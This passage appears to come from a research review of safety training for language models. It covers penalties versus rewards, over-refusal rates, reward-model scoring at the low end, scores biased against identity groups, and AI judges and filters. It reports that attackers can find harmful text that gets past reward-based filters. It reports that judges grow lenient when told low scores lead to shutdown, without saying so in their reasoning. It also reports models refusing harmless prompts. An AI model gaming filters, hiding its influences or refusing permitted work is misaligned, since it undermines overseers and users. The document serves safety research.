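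The experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, trained on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. On about 3,000 test entries, BSO beat Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO on both helpfulness and the share of harmless responses. These scores came from the Safe RLHF project's own reward and cost models, but BSO also ranked first on both when DeepSeek-V4 judged the Llama model's responses. None of these tests measured how often the models refuse harmless questions that look dangerous.

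Nguyen and colleagues tried penalties from 5 to 50 on the Qwen model. Small penalties improved harmlessness only slightly, and 30 gave the best balance. Results got worse from 40 upwards, which they attribute to the model avoiding anything risky. The worked example also gave 30, but this is a coincidence because the two calculations use different reward scales.

Their explanation may also be incomplete. In the version they recommend, the weight of a safe-winner, unsafe-loser pair grows exponentially with C. With their settings, the formula gives such a pair more than 10^15 times the weight of an ordinary pair at the start of training. They cap the size of each update, so the cap may matter as much as the penalty. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of rewards from that of penalties, because every change in weight applies equally to the reward for the winner and the penalty on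 the loser.

Pandit and colleagues used a fixed penalty of a different kind in October 2025. Their objective is

average of r − λ × max(average of c − d, 0)

The penalty applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a λ of R/ε guarantees that the best policy exceeds the limit by no more than ε. For example, with rewards up to 3 and an allowed excess of 0.1, λ is 30. If rewards can be as low as −R, the guarantee requires a λ twice as large. It covers only the average cost, so individual responses can still be harmful. In practice, the experiments used a moderate λ chosen by trial.

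They also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts (requests designed to get around a model's safety training), their model gave 14 unsafe responses (12%) and the Safe RLHF model gave 98 (82%). But the new cost model scored these responses, and it had also guided the training. The difference was smaller when people compared the responses. In 1,172 comparisons, they judged their model's response less harmful 677 times and the Safe RLHF model's 455 times, with 40 ties.

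The human verdicts on XSTest, a public set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones, are closer still. The new model correctly answered 225 of the harmless prompts and the old one 221, which implies over-refusal rates of 10% and 12%. The new model correctly refused 191 of the harmful prompts and the old one 179, so they failed on 4.5% and 10.5%. This is a modest improvement in safety with no sign of more over-refusal. The cost model and the penalty changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. Neither change reversed or removed one of the signals.

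### Paying for useful answers

A developer can reward a model more for answering a harmless question than for refusing it, instead of searching for a penalty in the right range. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, using a scheme in the style of OpenAI's rule-based rewards. A safe response to a harmful prompt earns 1.5. On a prompt that is sensitive but harmless, a safe response earns 0.5 and answering the question earns another 1.0.

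Refusing a harmless prompt therefore receives a reward of 0.5, while a safe answer receives 1.5. If the judge wrongly flags the answer as unsafe, the answer loses the 0.5 for safety but keeps the 1.0 for answering. This is still twice the reward for refusing, so false alarms alone never give refusal the higher reward. However, the method requires someone to sort the training prompts into harmful and harmless first.

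Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters were first trained to imitate examples in which a model could look up written safety rules when it needed them. They were then trained by reinforcement learning with the rewards above. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model in per cent. The first column is an average over five safety benchmarks, and the last is an average over four sets of harmless prompts, including XSTest.

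| Qwen3-8B | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal, four other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.1 | 15.1 | 2.6 |
| After imitation | 2.8 | 43.8 | 7.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 1.0 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

Imitation, a purely positive signal, brought most of the gain in safety and also caused the over-refusal. Reinforcement learning then removed much of the over-refusal without making the model less safe. Wang and colleagues report average over-refusal slightly below that of the untrained model, but this depends on OR-Bench-Hard, a test from the same collection as the harmless training prompts. On the other four sets, the fully trained model refused more often than the untrained one, and the same was true at the other two model sizes. Qwen3-Guard scored responses in both training and testing.

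In one side experiment, a small penalty had a large effect. The 4-billion-parameter model was looking up the rules too often, so the researchers subtracted 0.1 from the reward each time it did so on a harmless prompt. Within 50 training steps, it stopped looking them up on such prompts altogether.

This is probably because GRPO standardises rewards within each group. If eight responses all earn 1.5 and four of them then lose 0.1, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if those four had lost the full 1.5. A bonus of 0.1 for not looking up the rules would have produced the same advantages. The experiment therefore shows that under GRPO even a tiny difference in reward can dominate when nothing else distinguishes the responses, but it isn't evidence that penalties are especially harsh. Wang and colleagues had more success when they gave more weight to whichever behaviour was rarer in a group.

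### Opposite rewards in one response

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, used the same harmfulness score as a reward in one part of a response and as a penalty in another. They suspected that reasoning models refuse ambiguous questions because they avoid thinking through what a harmful answer would involve, and so never find out whether the request is harmful. On harmful prompts, the reward for the model's reasoning therefore rose with its harmfulness score, up to a cap of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward for the final answer was 1 minus its harmfulness score. On harmless prompts, the model received a reward for being helpful and not refusing.

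The experiments started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already had some safety training. When every token received the sum of both rewards, answers soon became safe, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful, even on harmless prompts. Answers to harmless prompts also became less helpful. Using separate rewards for the reasoning and the answer avoided these problems.

Safety was the share of attacks on HarmBench prompts that the model withstood, using two automated attack methods. Usefulness was the share of harmless prompts it answered across XSTest and two similar sets. The main score was the quadratic mean of the two rates (the square root of the average of their squares). It was 0.930 with separate rewards, 0.910 when every token received their sum, and 0.892 when only the answer's safety counted on harmful prompts.

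The quadratic mean is an odd way to measure balance because it favours uneven results. A model that scores 100% on one rate and 80% on the other gets 0.906, while one with 90% on both gets 0.900. A score of 0.930 still means that neither rate is below 85%, so attack success and over-refusal were each at most 15%. A score of 0.892 allows up to 23% for either.

The separately rewarded model also gave the safest answers when an attacker wrote the beginning of its reasoning. On one set of harmful prompts, its answers had an average safety score of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the model whose reward counted only the answer's safety. Kim and Kumar judged safety by the final answer alone, so a developer who shows users the reasoning would have to filter it. They compared where to apply each reward, so their results don't show whether rewarding safe answers works better than penalising unsafe ones.

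### When every response is unsafe

GRPO ignores groups whose responses all get the same reward, which in safety training can leave a dangerous behaviour untouched. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, found in a preliminary experiment that half of all groups of eight responses to harmful prompts were entirely unsafe. If p is the chance of a safe response, a group of G responses contains both kinds with probability

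1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each response has a 5% chance of being safe, only 34% of groups of eight contain both safe and unsafe responses. Almost all the other groups contain only unsafe responses.

Developers often add a bonus for randomness to keep a model exploring, but this can make matters worse when every response within reach is unsafe. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the bonus and the pull towards the starting model have equal weight, two unsafe answers with probabilities of 90% and 10% end up at 75% and 25%, so the model is as harmful as before but in more varied ways. In training, they also found that unsafe responses to difficult prompts remained common and became more diverse.

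The Beacon method trains the model to imitate a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt, alongside a modified GRPO that keeps only the responses with the largest contrasts. On harmless prompts, the reward is the lower of the response's safety score and the average of its safety, usefulness and honesty scores. A refusal that scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.8 for honesty gets a reward of 0.6, while a response that scores 0.9 on all three gets 0.9. Beacon pulls the model towards its starting version only on harmless prompts.

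Chen and colleagues compared Beacon with methods that only imitate examples and with ordinary GRPO. The table gives the average percentage of harmful responses on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, followed by the percentage of over-refusals on XSTest. They average all four numbers, which hides the differences between harm and over-refusal.

| | Qwen3-8B: harmful | Qwen3-8B: over-refusal | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B: harmful | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B: over-refusal |
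|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 0.4 | 52.0 | 0.4 |
| DirectRefusal (imitates refusals) | 18.1 | 37.6 | 21.9 | 50.0 |
| ThinkSafe (imitates safe responses) | 5.6 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 1.6 |
| GRPO | 20.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Beacon | 2.1 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 0.4 |

Beacon had the lowest average harmful-response rate for both models and for the two others tested, Qwen3-4B (1.9%) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B (21.5%). Over-refusal never exceeded 1.2%.

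Training without penalties can also cause over-refusal. DirectRefusal uses no penalties and had the highest over-refusal in the table. A model trained to imitate refusals can learn to refuse in general, just as a model penalized for harm can learn that refusing is safest. DirectRefusal and ThinkSafe differ in which examples they reward.

### How close the evidence comes to a direct comparison

None of these experiments trained identical copies of a model, one only on safe responses and the other only on unsafe ones, as Zhu and colleagues did with right and wrong answers in maths. The nearest equivalent is the comparison between ThinkSafe, which uses only positive signals, and GRPO, which uses both kinds. On Qwen3-8B, 5.6% of responses were harmful after ThinkSafe, against 20.0% after GRPO. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, GRPO reduced harm more but raised over-refusal to 25.6%. Results for the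 other two models followed the same pattern by family, although over-refusal rose less on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. One possible reason for the difference between families is that the DeepSeek models initially gave harmful responses more than half the time, which may have given GRPO more mixed groups to learn from. The two methods also differ in many ways besides the sign of the signal, including the source of the training responses.

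Chen and colleagues report two other results on handling groups in which every response is unsafe. NGRPO, a variant of GRPO, adds an imaginary perfect response to each group, so that all the real responses in a uniformly bad group fall below the average and are penalized. This didn't reduce harmful responses on Qwen3-8B, where the rate was 20.6%, against 20.0% for ordinary GRPO. Safe reference answers did help, as Beacon's average error, counting both harm and over-refusal, was 4.68% without them and 1.88% with them. Over-refusal was about the same, at 1.6% and 1.2%.

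The pattern fits the theory of individual updates, since a reference answer supplies a safe alternative that penalties can't create. But NGRPO lacked Beacon's other components, so the two tests didn't start from the same baseline. Imitation followed by ordinary GRPO still left 16.1% of responses harmful, so good examples help more in some combinations than in others.

The ablation figures also warrant some caution, because one row lists an average error of 2.36% alongside over-refusal of 14.4%. Over-refusal alone would add 3.6 points to an average over the four benchmarks in the main results, so either at least one of the two figures is wrong or the average means something else in that row.

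## Measurements of reward models: which end of the scale is finer

Safety training and filtering both need scores that separate harmful responses from merely poor ones. A reward model can rank good responses well and still give almost the same score to everything bad. The most detailed evidence on this comes from the vocabulary test by Christian and colleagues, which uses the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

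### Scoring every one-word answer

The researchers chose ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters from the January 2025 leaderboard of RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Four are built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3. The Gemma vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and the Llama one about 128,000. Scoring every token means the result doesn't depend on which answers a researcher thinks to try, but many of the tokens are word fragments, emoji or bits of computer code.

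The skewness of the token scores was positive in all ten models, ranging from 0.07, which is practically symmetric, to 1.76. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when the long tail is at the top, typically with most tokens scoring low and a few much higher.

The long upper tail is weak evidence about how these models treat harm. Few tokens are sensible answers to the question, so even a perfect judge would give most of them low scores. With full responses, the longer tail can be at the bottom. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports the scores of 8,192 responses from a small Qwen model to each of four prompts. Skewness was negative for all four, between −0.75 and −0.22, probably because a competent model writes mostly decent answers and a few bad ones. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) found two clusters of scores when a model answered the same maths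 problem 1,024 times. The paper suggests that Bradley-Terry training pushes responses into a preferred and a rejected group, but the clusters could also be right and wrong answers.

### Positive and negative words

Christian and colleagues therefore also used words that psychologists had already rated for emotional value. One of the lists they used, AFINN-111, runs from −5 for the most negative words to +5 for the most positive. For each reward model, they fitted separate lines relating reward score to rating for the positive and negative words. A slope of 0.4 would mean that a word rated one point more positive scores 0.4 higher on average.

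The slope was steeper for positive words in eight of the ten models. For "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" it was steeper for positive words in nine. When the question was about the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, and the slope was on average steeper for them. Only five of the ten models showed this reversal, so it is much less consistent than the original pattern. The ten models are also not independent tests, because several share a developer and all build on one of two model families.

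The reversal suggests that these models make finer distinctions among words that suit the question, rather than simply treating negative words coarsely. "Murder", for example, is a poor answer to the first question but a reasonable one to the third.

This matters for harm because harmful responses are supposed to score low. Suppose a reward model gives an excellent answer 4, an adequate one 2, a rude one −1 and a dangerous one −1.1. The ranking is correct, but training on the raw scores rewards going from adequate to excellent 20 times as much as going from dangerous to rude. GRPO would amplify the difference of 0.1 if a group contained only rude and dangerous answers, but it would also amplify any scoring error of that size.

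A steeper slope doesn't always mean better discrimination. Suppose positive words have a slope of 0.4 and their scores typically differ from the line by 1, while negative words have a slope of 0.2 and their scores typically differ from it by 0.3. A one-point difference in sentiment is then easier to detect among the negative words. Christian and colleagues report that scores for positive words were more spread out, and some of that spread may be noise.

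*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) proves that a reward model can correctly order every pair of responses that differ in quality and still assign different scores to responses of equal quality. If the noise in each score is spread evenly over a range as wide as one step in quality, the scores of two equally good responses differ by more than a tenth of a step 81% of the time. A scale can therefore look fine-grained at the top because noise gives equally good responses different scores.

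### Comparing the models with people

Rankings avoid this problem because they ignore the size of the gaps between scores. Christian and colleagues took human rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors pick which of two things, people or ideas they rank higher. The data covered about 7,500 items and 1.8 million comparisons from 12,515 users. The reward models scored each of these items as an answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

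Kendall's τ measures agreement between a model's ranking and the human ranking, and is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement was 0.29 over the whole list, 0.19 among the 100 highest-rated items and 0.08 among the 100 lowest. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.19 means that the model orders about 60% of pairs the same way people do, and a τ of 0.08 means 54%, which is barely better than guessing. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most models ranked it substantially higher.

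This is better evidence of a weak low end than the slopes are, but the human ranking may also be less reliable at that end. Items averaged 479 comparisons, but "Penile injury" had only six. If other unpleasant items also had few, low agreement at the bottom would partly reflect noise in the human data. The visitors also weren't a representative sample, and they were ranking concepts, not judging whether an assistant's response was safe.

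### Does the question put to raters cause it?

Christian and colleagues suggest that the low end may be coarse because developers ask raters which response is better, not which is worse. They base this on studies in which people pay more attention to good features when choosing an option and to bad features when rejecting one. They didn't train any reward models to test the idea. Picking the better of two responses also identifies the worse one, so the wording could matter only by changing what raters notice.

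The pattern may instead come from the language model the reward model is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the same ten reward models with 54 prompts, half asking for something good and half for something bad. When the prompt asked for something good, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships. These preferences reversed when the prompt asked for something bad. The underlying language models showed the same reversal in their token probabilities before preference training.

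They then trained reward models from both bases on identical data. The difference between the two shrank early in training and then levelled off. Removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons, and a similar experiment with Qwen suggested that even this many isn't always enough. So the base model can affect how a reward model responds to positive and negative questions, whatever the raters saw. But this study compared kinds of values, not the slopes for positive and negative words. The team saved copies of its reward models every 1,000 training steps, so measuring the slopes in those copies would show whether preference training creates the imbalance. Testing the conjecture itself would require varying the question put to raters.

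### How much harmlessness adds to a score

Scores for single words don't show how a reward model scores a harmful paragraph. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined scores for whole dialogues, using Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each dialogue for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment, and the team used regression to estimate how much the features added to the scores. They then compared two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project, only one of which had been trained on this dataset.

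With the other features equal, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text in the model without that training and 2.09 points higher in the model with it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 2.09 gives the harmless response an 89% chance of being preferred. The score advantage for eloquent text fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Preference training can therefore teach a clear distinction between harmful and harmless text. But each dialogue was labeled only as harmless or not, so the regression can't show whether the model distinguishes mild harm from serious harm.

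The trained model also made many errors that the average doesn't show. It gave the higher score to the response people had rejected in 26% of pairs. In 8% of pairs, the model without this training ranked the responses correctly and the trained model did not. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time where both models disagreed with it, compared with 86% where both models matched it. Rewriting responses in a more positive tone made misrankings more likely, which is worrying if harmful advice can be written in that tone.

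Revel and colleagues also asked which response in each pair had influenced the reward model. Harmlessness was associated with a change in scores in both preferred and rejected responses, while helpfulness had a detectable effect only in rejected ones. This fits poorly with Cheng's view that models have to learn helpfulness from positive preferences. But it is weak evidence, because they measured change by the angle between a pair's old and new scores, which mixes the changes to both responses.

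### Finding responses with the wrong score

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, searched separately for two kinds of error: good responses that score below their bad counterparts, and bad responses that score above their good counterparts. If a filter used these scores, the first kind would tend to make it block harmless text, and the second to make it let harmful text through.

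To find good responses with low scores, they started with a language model trained to give preferred responses. At each step they took its most likely next tokens and picked one that lowered the reward while keeping the text fluent. To find bad responses with high scores, they trained a language model on reversed preferences and picked tokens that raised the reward. They tested reward models based on Mistral 7B on two safety datasets, using 512 test examples from each.

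The guided search found both bad responses with high scores and good responses with low ones. Simpler methods, such as random changes to the text, also found the first kind but largely failed to find the second. If this holds for other reward models, an attacker could get harmful text past a reward-based filter without knowing much about the model, while a developer would need a more deliberate search to find what the filter wrongly blocks. The result fits the idea of a coarse low end, but the tests counted a change as successful only if it reversed the reward model's ranking, so they don't measure how finely the model separates bad responses from one another.

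Pathmanathan and Huang then added corrected examples for 5% of the training pairs and retrained. The new reward models were more robust to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspelled harmful words, and about as accurate as before on ordinary pairs. The added examples corrected both kinds of error, so the result doesn't show which correction helped more.

### Low scores for identity groups

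Some words scored low for reasons that had nothing to do with the question. In one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the vocabulary, above only a fragment of computer code. In a Gemma model from the same developer, "blacks" scored about the same as "killers". Christian and colleagues also searched for the highest- and lowest-scoring answers of two or three tokens. "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers, both when the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. On the EloEverything list, people ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average.

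Christian and colleagues think these words appear disproportionately in rejected or unsafe training examples, so the reward model learns to penalise the word instead of the abuse around it. Earlier hate-speech detectors similarly flagged harmless sentences containing words such as "Muslim". The low scores for both questions support this explanation, because if the model had treated the words only as bad things, they should have scored well as answers to the second. But Christian and colleagues didn't count the words in the training data, which is often poorly documented.

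Negative signals generally carry this risk because a negative label on a whole response also penalises its harmless words, just as marking a maths solution wrong also penalises its correct steps. Positive examples that mention the same groups would help the reward model distinguish harmless mentions from harmful ones.

Low scores for a group's name don't protect its members from abuse either. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and that prompting them to adopt a group's preferences wasn't enough to correct this. Demir and colleagues tested a newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, on pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or sex. It tended to score the same response higher when the prompt described a white or male person. GRPO would cancel such a difference if it were constant, but a filter with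 a fixed threshold could block an answer for one user and allow the same answer for another.

### Accurate rankings without a usable threshold

Reward models that seem coarse at the low end can still do well on safety benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 450 safety prompts, each with one correct response and three incorrect ones. A model earns a point if it scores the correct response highest, so guessing would earn 25%. The paper's list of leading models includes four of the ten from the vocabulary test.

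| Reward model | Skewness in the vocabulary test | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 0.07 | 96.9% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 0.44 | 95.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.88 | 94.2% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 91.8% |

Accuracy falls as the upper tail gets longer, as we'd expect if bunching low scores together made harm harder to recognise. But with only four models, this pattern could be due to chance, and the least accurate model is also by far the smallest, so its size may explain its low accuracy.

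The safety test doesn't measure whether a model can tell bad responses from very bad ones, because it gives no credit for ordering the three incorrect responses. It is also a weak measure of over-refusal. Malik and colleagues describe each item as one response that declines the request and three that comply, so a model that always favoured refusals would do very well. Such a bias is plausible, since *RewardBench* (2024), the earlier version, found that some reward models tended to favour refusal for every request and others tended to favour compliance. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of the newer safety items. In one, the supposedly correct response refuses on copyright grounds to write a *Game of Thrones* script.

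Even perfect accuracy on such a test wouldn't guarantee a usable filter. Suppose a reward model scores four responses to each of three prompts:

| Response | Birthday speech | Medicine question | Lock question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Adequate | 5.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Useless but harmless | 3.2 | −0.8 | −3.8 |
| Dangerous | 3.0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |

The model orders all six pairs within each prompt correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. A filter needs a threshold just above 3.0 to block all three dangerous responses, but that threshold also blocks six of the nine harmless ones, including the excellent answers about medicine and locks. The highest threshold that passes every harmless response is −3.8, which catches only one of the three dangerous ones. A threshold of −0.9 catches two dangerous responses and blocks two harmless ones.

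Differences between prompts cause most of this trouble. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski examined a correction that scores separate reference responses to the same prompt and subtracts an offset based on their scores from every candidate's score, which keeps the candidates in order. In the example, subtracting each prompt's average gives dangerous responses −1.675 and useless ones −1.475 on every prompt, so a threshold of −1.6 separates them. But the gap is only 0.2, and small errors in the scores would undo the separation. The correction also depends on the references, because a dangerous response would look average if they were all dangerous.

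Real scores also shift with the question. For one of the Gemma models in the vocabulary test, the best three-token answers that Christian and colleagues found scored 9.4 when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and 4.6 when it asked for the worst. A threshold of 5 would reject even the best answer they found to the second question.

Developers sometimes use fixed thresholds anyway. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) counted responses scoring below −3 as harmful, because harmful responses in the study had scored below −4 and benign ones between about −2 and +1. That may work for similar prompts, but a survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), advises treating such scores as relative rankings unless someone has checked that they mean the same thing across prompts. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) checks how well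 a model predicts choices between responses to the same prompt. That isn't enough to show that scores are comparable across prompts, because those choices don't reveal the prompt's offset, the amount added to every score for that prompt.

### Letting raters reject everything

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give zero a fixed meaning by letting raters reject all the responses. A response's score then works like an outcome reward model's logit, with zero meaning that raters are equally likely to accept or reject it. The score already accounts for raters being stricter about some prompts than others, so the same threshold applies to every prompt. The rejections are a negative signal that ordinary comparisons lack, because choosing the better of two bad responses doesn't reveal that both are bad. Some developers already collect this information but discard it. Rho and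 Lee mention a dataset whose creators removed the examples labeled "Neither response is valid".

The test of this idea used generated film reviews, where the task was to produce the right sentiment. The usual method was to generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. This method returned an unacceptable response more than twice as often with 32 responses as with 1. Allowing the system to return nothing unless a response passed a calibrated threshold cut these failures by 70%. The test didn't involve harmful content. Raters can reject a response because it is useless or because it is dangerous, so a safety filter would need raters to reject only for harm. Classifiers built to detect harm learn directly from such labels.

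The meaning of a zero score also depends on the training data keeping positive and negative labels in their natural proportions. Suppose raters accept 90% of responses and reject 10%, and a developer resamples the data to make the two groups equal in size. Rho and Lee's formula for the resulting bias gives ln(0.5/0.9) − ln(0.5/0.1), which is about −2.2. A response with a true score of +2, which 88% of raters would accept, then scores −0.2, so a filter with its threshold at zero blocks it.

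## Tests of AI judges and output filters on harmful responses

An AI judge needs only a prompt, so researchers test it by adding favourable or unfavourable information to the prompt and measuring how much the verdict changes. A trained filter needs labelled examples of what to block and what to allow, so the main question is how much harmful and harmless text to include in its training data.

### Notes that praise or criticise an answer

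In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how judges react to information irrelevant to whether an answer is right. They took answers to 4,500 questions in subjects such as maths, science and medicine, and made seven favourable and seven unfavourable versions of each. Some versions added a note, for example that most reviewers had liked or disliked the answer. Others changed the answer's tone, length or citations but kept its substance. The judges scored every version from 1 to 10.

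The unfavourable changes lowered GPT-4.1's average score by 0.35 to 0.86 points, depending on the wording of the scoring prompt. The effect sizes (the change divided by the typical spread of the scores) range from −0.35 to −0.58. The favourable changes never moved the average by more than 0.06 points. They still had almost no effect when GPT-4.1 was told to mark strictly and gave the original answers about 5.3 instead of 8.5, so a lack of room at the top of the scale doesn't explain the result.

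Six other judges showed the same pattern, with effect sizes between −0.39 and −0.65 for unfavourable changes and between +0.04 and +0.16 for favourable ones. But the favourable averages exclude two of the seven changes, which lowered scores when they should have raised them.

| What changed | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinion | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Author's social identity | −0.19 | −0.94 |
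| Citations | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Length | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Claim of careful revision | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| Model named as the source | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |

The favourable version had the larger effect for claims of revision and for tone. The pairs also aren't matched in strength. One note attributes the answer to "a known extremist" and its favourable counterpart to an LGBTQ+ advocate, so some of the asymmetry may come from the choice of notes.

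People who compared the original and altered answers rated them as practically equal in quality, so the judges lowered their scores too much. The lower scores also don't show better detection of faults, because the changes introduced none. A test of detection would add real flaws and merits of similar size to the answers. It would also need harmful responses, since Xu and colleagues studied only quality.

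The different drops in score seem to have partly the same cause. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a vector to the model's internal activations lowered the scores it gave, as an unfavourable note did, and subtracting the vector undid 52 to 62% of the shift caused by a note. Using the vector for a different kind of note still moved the scores, but by less than half as much, so the judge doesn't seem to have a single internal setting for how negative it is.

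### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Developers can save money by having a judge assess many items in one conversation, but its earlier verdicts then become part of its input. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models whether code was ready for use, whether meals were healthy and whether forum comments were appropriate; only the last task concerns harm. Each model judged 63 items, each on its own and again after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split.

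A mostly "no" history changed how often judges gave a particular answer by 16.9 percentage points on average, 1.52 times the 11.1-point change from a mostly "yes" history. Temkit also concludes that even a balanced history pushes judges towards "no".

The direction of the effect is less certain than its size. The paper's formula scores a mostly "no" or balanced history by the increase in the share of "no" answers. The average scores are −0.113 and −0.101, which would mean "no" became about 11 and 10 points less common, but Temkit interprets them the opposite way. In a follow-up on the code questions, two models became more likely to answer "yes" after every kind of history, including the mostly "no" ones, which fits the formula better than Temkit's interpretation. The experiment shows that earlier verdicts affect later ones, and probably that negative verdicts have more effect, but it doesn't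 establish that negative verdicts make a judge harsher.

The wording of the question is another difficulty, because "no" was the unfavourable answer in all three subjects. If a judge is biased towards the word "no", it will be stricter when asked "Is this comment appropriate?" and more lenient when asked "Is this comment harmful?" Another follow-up suggested that both the word and its meaning contribute, but it had too few items to show which matters more in any one model.

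The average effect for forum comments was only about 3 points, with a confidence interval that just included zero. Across all subjects, the effect was roughly twice as large on items the model was already unsure about, which are also the items where a moderator most needs a reliable verdict. Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each item, which removes the bias regardless of its direction.

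### Telling the judge what a score will lead to

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used three open models as judges to label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. Of these, 1,200 answered prompts from HarmBench and WildGuard, two collections of harmful or adversarial prompts. The rest answered ordinary questions from MT-Bench, a test of response quality. Some prompts to the judges included a warning that models with low scores would be retrained or shut down. Others included a statement that models with high scores would reach millions of users.

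The researchers expected threats about low scores to make the judges lenient and the promise attached to high scores to make them strict. But the largest drop in flagged responses that they highlight came from the promise. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful responses to HarmBench prompts when its instructions mentioned no consequences, and 23.3% when high scores led to wide release. The threat of shutdown lowered the figure only to 30.8%, although the paper's discussion attributes the larger drop to that threat.

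The following changes in the share of responses flagged as unsafe, in percentage points, are averages of the individual results across all three judges and all four kinds of response.

| Stated consequence | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores lead to retraining | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| Low scores lead to shutdown | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| High scores lead to wide release | −2.8 | +0.4 |

Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.6 to 3.0 points across both collections, but these averages don't match their individual results. On HarmBench, the judges became more lenient whether the stated consequence was good or bad for the model, so there is little sign that negative consequences have a special effect. The experiment also didn't test an equally long note about something irrelevant. Merely mentioning an official evaluation may have been enough to change the verdicts.

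A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgements. A developer who read the reasoning to check for this influence would probably miss it.

In the same data, judges sometimes confused poor quality with harm. When the prompt mentioned no consequences, Qwen2.5-72B labelled 77% of refusals to MT-Bench's ordinary questions "unsafe", and DeepSeek-V3 labelled 55% that way. Refusing to answer an ordinary question is unhelpful but not dangerous. If a developer used these labels to measure harm, needless refusals would count as harmful responses.

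Without any stated consequences, the three judges flagged 74 to 96% of the overtly harmful responses to HarmBench prompts and 9 to 14% of the safe ones. The retraining threat lowered Qwen2.5-72B's recall on this set from 96.0% to 94.7% and its false positive rate from 10.0% to 7.3%. It flagged fewer harmful and safe responses, as it would with a higher threshold for flagging.

### What a filter learns from each kind of example

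A filter can score how closely a response resembles known harm, how closely it resembles permitted content, or how it compares with both. Suppose it looks for only three features, which appear in harmful and harmless responses at these made-up rates:

| Feature | Harmful responses | Harmless responses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities of a toxic chemical | 60% | 0.5% | 120 |
| Numbered steps | 60% | 20% | 3 |
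| Text in Icelandic | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 |

A filter trained only on harmful responses learns only the first column of percentages. It treats toxic quantities and numbered steps as equally strong signs of harm, so it would block recipes. A filter trained only on permitted responses learns only the second column. It may catch a new kind of harm that nobody thought to list, because it flags whatever is rare in permitted responses. But toxic quantities and Icelandic are equally rare there, so it would also block harmless Icelandic text.

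Training on both harmful and harmless text lets the filter learn the ratio of how often a feature appears in each, which measures how strongly the feature points to harm. Likra makes a similar comparison by subtracting one model's scores for an answer from another's. During a filter's training, a "harmful" label raises the harm score of similar text and a "harmless" label lowers it, so each limits how far the other's effect spreads.

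### Constitutional classifiers

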